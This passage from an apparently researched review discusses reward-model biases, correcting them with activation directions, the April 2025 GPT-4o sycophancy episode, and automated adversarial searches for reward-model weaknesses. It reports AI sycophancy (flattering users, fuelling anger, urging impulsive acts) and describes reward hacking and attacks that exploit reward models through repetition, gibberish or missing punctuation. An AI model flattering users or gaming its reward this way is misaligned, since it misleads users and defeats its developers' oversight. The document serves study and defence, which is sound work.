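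The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute size. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen 0.6B's scores and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Squaring these values gives the rough share of variation each accounts for, about 1% for the average correlation and 14% for the largest.

This is the weakest evidence of the five because it does not control for quality. All five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, so a reward model's bias toward its own base model can't be the main explanation. Either better quality or similar training data could explain the higher scores.

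### Subtracting a direction from the score

A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers called activations. Its last part, the reward head, converts this list into the score. Fein and colleagues correct biases, such as the one for length, by changing the list before it reaches the reward head.

1. They run the padded and the concise correct answers through the reward model and record the activations at the last word or word fragment of each.
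2. They average the activations of the padded answers, average those of the concise ones, and subtract the second average from the first. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction, p, that points from concise to padded.
3. For a new response with activations h, they calculate p·h by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This measures how far the response lies in the padded direction.
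4. They subtract that component, which gives h′ = h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, nothing remains in the direction p.
5. The reward head scores h′ instead of h.

In most reward models the reward head is a weighted sum, with weights w. The corrected score is then

w·h − α(p·h)(w·p).

The term w·p is the number of points the reward head gives for one unit of padding. If w·p is −0.5, as it might be in a model that penalizes padding, and a response lies 4 units in the padded direction, the correction adds 2 points to the response's score. In a model that rewards padding, w·p is positive and the same formula subtracts points, so one method can correct both DeBERTa and the newer models.

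The method's main limitation is that its formula applies the same adjustment per unit to every response, so the correction also removes any deserved reward for that direction.

The method needs only a few hundred labelled examples for most datasets and no retraining, unlike counterfactual augmentation. To correct several biases at once, the researchers first remove any overlap between the directions to avoid subtracting the same component twice.

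### Which biases yield

Correcting for length and hedging biases mostly worked. The correction reduced the AllenAI model's padding loss from 25 points to 6.4, but Skywork-Llama 8B's only from 7.5 to 5.5. The average loss from hedging almost disappeared. The hedging correction also generalized to RewardBench 2, where it changed the preferred response in 257 cases. On a 1-to-10 scale of expressed uncertainty, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses 3.29 on average, compared with 2.40 for the ones they replaced.

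This correction also weakened a justified preference. On questions Skywork-Llama 8B could answer, it originally preferred the blunt correct answer to the hedged correct one in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. After the correction, it did so in 59% to 74%, although by the researchers' standard the blunt answer should score higher. On questions the model got wrong, the preference for bluntness fell further, to between 23% and 51%, so the corrected scores still partly reflect whether doubt is appropriate.

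The right strength also varies between models, so a developer would have to choose α separately for each one. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it got the question right. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama 8B. At half strength, Skywork-Llama 8B stayed at 0.35.

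Fein and colleagues also count position bias among the biases that the correction reduces, but the results are mixed. On the mathematics questions, the correction reduced DeBERTa's spread across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork-Llama 8B's almost unchanged, from 7.6 to 7.7.

Sycophancy is hard to correct. In the AllenAI model, the correction reduced useful agreement with users without reliably reducing the harmful kind. When the user suggested the right answer to a question the model got wrong by itself, the suggestion led the model to that answer 70% to 96% of the time before the correction, depending on the dataset, but only 20% to 37% of the time afterwards. On mathematics, the model's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

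The likely reason is that good and bad agreement look much the same in the activations. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell them apart and measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on agreement, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 on telling padded answers from concise ones. If no direction separates good agreement from bad, subtracting a direction can't remove only the bad agreement.

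Fein and colleagues say that style bias also resists correction, but the evidence for this is weaker. They subtracted a sycophancy direction and rescored responses, but they don't report doing the same for style. In the classifier test, removing one direction reduced the AUC for style to between 0.53 and 0.62, similar to the result for length. By that measure, style looks more like the biases that can be corrected.

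Removing a bias is only useful if the reward model still scores good answers above bad ones. With the length correction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers counted a correction as harmless if they could rule out a loss of five points. This threshold is lenient, because five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

Each reward model also chose the best of 64 answers to the same question, which is closer to how developers use reward models. Correction raised average accuracy on mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. On general requests, an automatic judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected version's choices to the uncorrected version's in about 52% of comparisons for the three Skywork models, but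 in only 46% for the AllenAI model. The AllenAI model had been the only one to favour shorter answers to these requests, so correction made it choose longer ones, which the judge apparently rated lower.

### Shorter answers and more confidence

Correcting one bias might make another worse once a chat model trains on the scores. Lamparth and Fein call this reward bias substitution.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model, with Skywork-Llama 8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in a response, and repeated the training four times at each level. The table compares the results for no penalty and the 8-point penalty.

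| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on free-form trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage, at least in this setup. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

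Lamparth and Fein explain that once longer answers no longer raised the reward, the training pushed the chat model towards confident answers, which the reward model also overrates. That fits the hedging results for the same reward model. A simpler possibility is that caveats take up space, so a chat model under pressure to be brief might drop them even if the reward model did not overrate confidence. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that helps the model get the facts right. Repeating the training after projecting the hedging direction out of the reward model could separate these explanations. If confidence still rose, the reward model's overrating of it would not be the cause.

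The rise in confidence was also small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the result comes from one small chat model and one reward model. The penalty subtracted a fixed amount per token, which is cruder than the corrections researchers usually propose. The experiment is good evidence that correcting length bias can harm something else, but weaker evidence that a second bias in the reward model caused the harm.

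The evidence on whether penalising length increases sycophancy is mixed. Lamparth and Fein analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage models to side with the user, but in the training experiment it produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

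### Why a benchmark can miss the problem

The researchers also prove that a tester with a fixed set of responses cannot always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even knowing the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on the chat model that later trains on the scores.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose a chat model's responses vary in length and confidence, each with variance 1 around an average of 0, and the reward is length plus confidence. If the responses follow a normal distribution and training carries a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the average after training is

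(covariance matrix × reward weights) / β.

Let β be 1, and suppose that longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. Training on the original reward raises average confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a correction removes length from the reward, confidence rises by 1. The reward for confidence has not changed, but the reward for length had been reducing the rise. With a correlation of zero, confidence rises by 1 with or without the correction. With a correlation of +0.5, the correction lowers the rise from 1.5 to 1.

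A benchmark that scores a fixed set of responses will give the same result in all three cases. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, not how common they are. Its practical lesson is to train a chat model with the corrected reward, or at least have the reward model choose among many answers, and then measure the features that nobody meant to change. Of the 30 published corrections in the researchers' survey, twelve report an improvement in a chat model's actual outputs but do not track other biases well enough to rule out a substitution. None measured confidence in those outputs.

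Fixed tests can also miss a simpler failure, overcorrection. Lamparth and Fein rechecked a length correction published in 2025. It reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when all questions were pooled. But a reward model usually compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the correction often created a new bias. After it, all four newer models favoured shorter answers to general requests and longer answers to mathematics problems. In mathematics, the AllenAI model's accuracy when choosing among 64 answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers did not measure other biases in this test, so it is unclear whether any of them also grew.

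Lamparth and Fein point out that a longer answer can be better because it is more complete, although length also goes along with hedging and flattery. A correction that removes all reward for length may therefore remove some of the reward for completeness. They suggest applying a correction at several partial strengths. If a weaker version improves true quality, the full version was too strong, but if no strength does, the correction is probably removing something useful. The lightest penalty in their experiment was already 4 points per 100 tokens, so a lighter one might have shortened the answers without harm.

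### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had already shown what can happen when a developer changes the mix of rewards. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

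The update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage reprinted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". This implies that the primary signal had been limiting the flattery. Similarly, in the example with length and confidence, changing one part of the reward altered a behaviour that the part had been limiting.

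OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the company had told its testers to look at tone and style but had not specifically asked them about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in live comparisons liked it, and OpenAI released it. Those comparisons were a poor safeguard because, much like the new reward, they measured whether people liked a reply soon after reading it. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2022, when it scored its assistants with the same reward model it had used to train them.

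The episode shows that approval from real users can make a harmful reward when it carries too much weight, and that a large developer can miss the result if nobody measures the behaviour in question. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI blames its changes as a group and reconstructed its explanation after the event, without a controlled comparison. The episode also isn't a case of bias substitution as Lamparth and Fein define it, because OpenAI had added a signal and was not trying to correct a known bias.

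## Searching a reward model for failures nobody has listed

A test for length bias can find only length bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues and Fein and colleagues started with known biases. The alternative is to put the reward model in the loop, as Nie and colleagues did with classifiers, and search for any inputs it scores wrongly. Several groups have tried this since 2025, mostly using a language model instead of people to write the inputs.

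Such a search can find failures that few people would think to test for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose biases and refine them over repeated attempts. Their method recovered known biases and also showed that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

### Proposing a reason and testing it

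*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to explain a reward model's choices. The explainer receives a prompt and two responses, and is told which one scored higher.

1. The explainer proposes a reason for the higher score, for example that the response answers the question before giving context.
2. Another language model adds this feature to the lower-scored response and changes as little else as possible. If the reason is right, the score should rise.
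3. The same model removes the feature from the higher-scored response. The score should fall.

One prompt asked why cattle can fly. The lower-scored response was muddled and implied that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct answer to a later sentence in the higher-scored response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. The first edit also gave a confused response a clear, correct answer, so directness may not explain the whole rise.

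The explainer first learned to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o. Further training favoured reasons that had passed both edits over those that had not. The table gives the percentage of reasons for new pairs that passed both edits. The ranges cover three explainers built on different language models.

| Reward model | GPT-4o's reasons | Explainer, imitation only | Explainer, after feedback from the edits |
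|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6 | 31.8–33.0 | 44.4–48.4 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 35.0 | 25.5–27.7 | 38.0–41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 35.9–39.9 | 42.9–45.3 |

The feedback clearly helped, but more than half of the reasons still failed at least one edit. Some of the successes are luck, because any rise or fall counts, however small. If every edit were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, a quarter of useless reasons would pass both tests. The true figure could be higher, because He and colleagues start from one high-scoring response and one low-scoring response, and almost any rewrite might move both towards the average. They made random edits to check the quality of their rewriting, but they don't report how those edits changed the scores, which would have shown how often useless reasons pass.

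A reason that passes both edits need not be a bias. RM-Mistral-7B also favours answers that break a procedure into steps, which is often a merit. He and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a potential bias: the reward model must have preferred the response that people ranked lower, and the reason must pass both edits. They applied these to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, had GPT-5.5 group and filter the results, and ended up with six biases:

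- padding that repeats the same content
- more polished or technical wording
- restating details the user has already given
- adding neighbouring topics that nobody asked about
- more decisive wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect"
- precise-looking uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence" with nothing behind it

The last one contrasts with the hedging results of Fein and colleagues. Their reward models penalised "I'm not entirely sure", but this reward model apparently favours expressions of doubt that include a number.

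The search was less open than He and colleagues suggest. The prompt for generating reasons already lists unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and some of the explainer's training data came from the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Padding, polished wording and decisiveness were therefore already listed before the search began. The other three failures are better evidence that the method can find new ones.

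A feature can also meet both conditions without causing the disagreement. Suppose a reward model prefers the worse of two responses because it misses a factual error, and that response also has a numbered list. Adding and removing the list may move the score in the expected directions, so the list counts as a bias even though the error explains the disagreement. Only the disagreements among the 50 pairs are eligible, so a few such cases could change which features count as biases.

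### Training an attacker

An explainer can only comment on responses that already exist. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model overrates. A second reward model acts as the verifier. As long as the target scores a response above its average for ordinary responses to that prompt, the attacker's reward is

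target's score − λ × verifier's score,

with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise the reward is much lower. Both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the verifier earns 21 points, while one that scores 1 on both earns −9. The attacker therefore learns to write text that the target likes and the verifier considers terrible.

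Both parts of this formula matter. In a simulation that used a larger reward model in place of human opinion, 93% of attacks met a strict standard of success. Weighting the two scores equally reduced this to 16%, and removing the minimum score on the target reduced it to zero.

The weaknesses differed between reward models. Skywork's 27B model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, which fits the older finding that adversarial examples depend on the model used to collect them.

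Bukharin and colleagues had four people and two language models judge whether the attacks worked. An attack succeeded if the judge preferred the ordinary response and the reward model preferred the attacker's. The people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them.

| Reward model under attack | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
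|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

In the second row, Llama 405B missed most of the successes that people recognised. Part of the gap may arise because the language models had to choose the same response in both orders, which was a stricter rule. But DeepSeek-R1 had to meet the same rule and came much closer to the human figure. Llama 405B and the target belong to the same model family and may share a weakness. When people collected adversarial examples, verification mainly had to remove false successes. A machine judge can also discard a real success because the attack fools it too.

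The verifier inside the search has the same limitation. The verifier for the attacks on Skywork and Nemotron 340B was Llama-Nemotron 70B, which the third set of attacks showed to be vulnerable to gibberish. The attacker gains nothing from text that both reward models overrate, so the search tends to miss the weaknesses they share. Those may be the most important ones, since checking with a second reward model will not catch them.

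### Training on what the search finds

Bukharin and colleagues turned each successful attack into a preference pair that ranked an ordinary response above the attacker's, with no human labelling. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked again. Adding more pairs than that made the results worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another.

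A chat model trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. Its best performance in the simulation was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that reward hacking set in later. The reward model's RewardBench score barely moved, from 83.3 to 84.0, which supports Lamparth and Fein's advice to judge a correction by training a chat model with the corrected reward model. The procedure used three times as much computing as ordinary training.

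He and colleagues made their training pairs by adding a bias to the rejected response, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. They also ran the comparison missing from the earlier work, and trained each reward model on the same number of ordinary pairs. In the last column, half the pairs are ordinary and half target the biases.

| Reward model and test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Half ordinary, half bias pairs |
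|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Without this control, readers would have credited all of it to the bias pairs. The JudgeBiasBench results support the method better, since ordinary pairs account for less than a third of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. JudgeBiasBench is also the more independent test, because two of the researchers who wrote *RewardExplainer* helped create RewardHackBench. For Skywork-V2, the newest of the three models, the bias pairs added at most 0.4 points on either test.

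### Using edits to weight the training data

Training on edited text can teach a model new shortcuts, as Joshi and He found with classifiers. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits only to measure how much a reward model depends on four surface features named in advance: length, formatting, wordiness and tone. It searches for the original training pairs in which these features most sway the current reward model, then reduces the influence of those pairs.

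1. Before training, fixed rules edit the chosen response in each pair, for example by removing headings or repeated sentences. The rejected response stays the same.
2. During training, the current reward model scores the original pair and its edited versions. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and the margin change is the size of the difference between the original and edited margins.
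3. If the edited margin is negative, so that the rejected response now wins, this counts as a preference flip.
4. The pair's sensitivity s is the average margin change plus a penalty for the share of edits that cause a flip. Its weight in the training loss is the larger of 0.1 and 1 − s.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2, a margin of 0.8. If removing the headings lowers the chosen response's score to 1.7, the margin changes by 0.3 and the pair keeps 70% of its weight. If the score drops to 1.1, the rejected response scores higher and the weight falls to the minimum of 10%.

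The definition of a flip does not require the original margin to be positive, so a pair that the reward model already gets wrong counts as a flip even if the edit makes no difference. The method may therefore give less weight to difficult pairs as well as those that depend on a shortcut, and Liu and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

Reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and tested on three benchmarks from other sources.

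| Test | 4B, ordinary training | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary training | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

All of these are out-of-distribution tests. Liu and colleagues report no score on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, so the effect on familiar data is unknown. The largest gain is on hard pairs, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, but the smaller model only rose from below chance (50%) to chance level there. The larger model's gains on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are small enough to be noise, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

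The results depended on how often the researchers updated the sensitivity scores. When they calculated the scores only once, before training, the 4B model scored 66.4 on RM-Bench, worse than with ordinary training. The result improved steadily with more frequent updates, reaching 73.1 when they updated the scores throughout training. A pair that exposes a shortcut in one version of a reward model may therefore be less useful for finding shortcuts in the next version.

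Besides using the edited pairs for measurement, Liu and colleagues tried training on them. The average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to 74.4 or 73.8, depending on how much weight the edited pairs received. The drops are small, but they are in the same direction as the earlier results on classifiers.

### Failures that the reward model misses

A reward model's mistake does the most damage when the chat model actually writes the kind of text it overrates. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, search for such cases. An attacking language model writes a harmful request together with a harmful response and a safe one. The chat model answers the request, and a third language model judges the answer on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model also scores the attacker's two responses. This can reveal three kinds of failure:

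- The reward model overrates the harmful response, but the chat model answers safely.
- The chat model answers harmfully, but the reward model gives the answer a low score.
- The chat model answers harmfully and the reward model gives the answer a high score, so reinforcement learning would encourage more of the same.

Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model, using preference pairs from the cases it got wrong. They then use the repaired reward model to train the chat model on the requests that had caused those failures. They chose this order because, they argue, the old reward model would keep rewarding harmful answers.

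No experiment reversed the order of the two repairs, but one comparison comes close. Training the chat model on 3,000 attacks with the original reward model made 86% of its answers safe on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Repairing the reward model afterwards would not have changed that chat model. The full procedure reached 95% with 4,000 attacks and 91% with 2,000, so the amount of data can't explain its advantage. This is fairly good evidence for repairing the reward model first.

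The next table compares three versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter chat model. The general safety data consisted of 10,800 existing preference pairs.

| Measure | Helpfulness training only | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |

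Other researchers collected these test requests, so the improvement is not limited to attacks in the attacker's own style. The reward model also improved. Its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on a set of difficult safety comparisons in RewardBench, but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless requests, where it should prefer an answer to a refusal.

Refusing more requests was again an easy way to raise the safety score. Both repairs include harmless requests that look harmful. Without them, the chat model's score on StrongReject rose to 99%, but the model refused 19% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Liang and colleagues also make the attacker return more often to kinds of attack that have already worked. In an ablation where the attacker chose evenly among kinds of attack, the safety score on HarmBench fell from 95% to 88%.

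### Who checks the verifier

In *Adversarial NLI*, people checked every apparent success, but in the automated searches they check a small sample or nothing.

*ARES* has the most direct check of its judge. Three security researchers labelled 100 of the chat model's answers from the search, and they agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A judge with the same instructions also produced the safety scores after the repair, when the chat model was writing different answers, but the paper reports no check of those scores. The sample also leaves out the attacker's own responses, which help train the reward model. Their labels assume that the attacker followed its instructions to write one harmful and one safe response.

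For *RewardExplainer*, GPT-4o added the biases to the rejected responses, and a separate call to GPT-4o decided whether the chosen response was still better. This check was strict, at least for RM-Mistral, where it and a length filter left 775 of about 3,000 pairs. But any blind spot in GPT-4o could affect both the writing and the checking. *RewardExplainer* also doesn't say where the human preferences for the 50 pairs came from. A language model labeled UltraFeedback, the main source of response pairs. If the 50 pairs came from there, the first condition for a bias would mean only that two models disagreed.

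Liu and colleagues check edited responses by word overlap instead of using a judge. An edited response passes if it shares at least 55% of its words with the original. The thresholds are higher for mathematics and code, where all numbers must also remain. An edit can meet the 55% threshold and still remove something important. Lowering the score would then be correct, but the method would count the drop as dependence on a shortcut.

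### One repair, two rounds

Automation makes extra rounds much faster. Liang and colleagues found 4,000 failures in nine hours on eight graphics processors and completed the repair in another four hours, but they repaired the system only once. When they searched again after the repair, the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They describe the remaining failures as mostly ambiguous cases and argue that removing them would make the chat model refuse too much, but they didn't test this by training on those failures.

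Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeded. The study by He and colleagues covered one cycle of finding biases and retraining, and didn't search the repaired reward models for new biases. None of these projects ran long enough to test the theory that progress stalls after about three rounds, or to look for the advantage of retraining that Wallace and colleagues observed in later rounds.

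A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence that other attackers would find none. Both repeated searches used the same method that supplied the training data, and the attackers in *ARES* drew on the same topics and tactics as before. People may find weaknesses that an automated search cannot reach, but neither group reported having people attack the repaired system.
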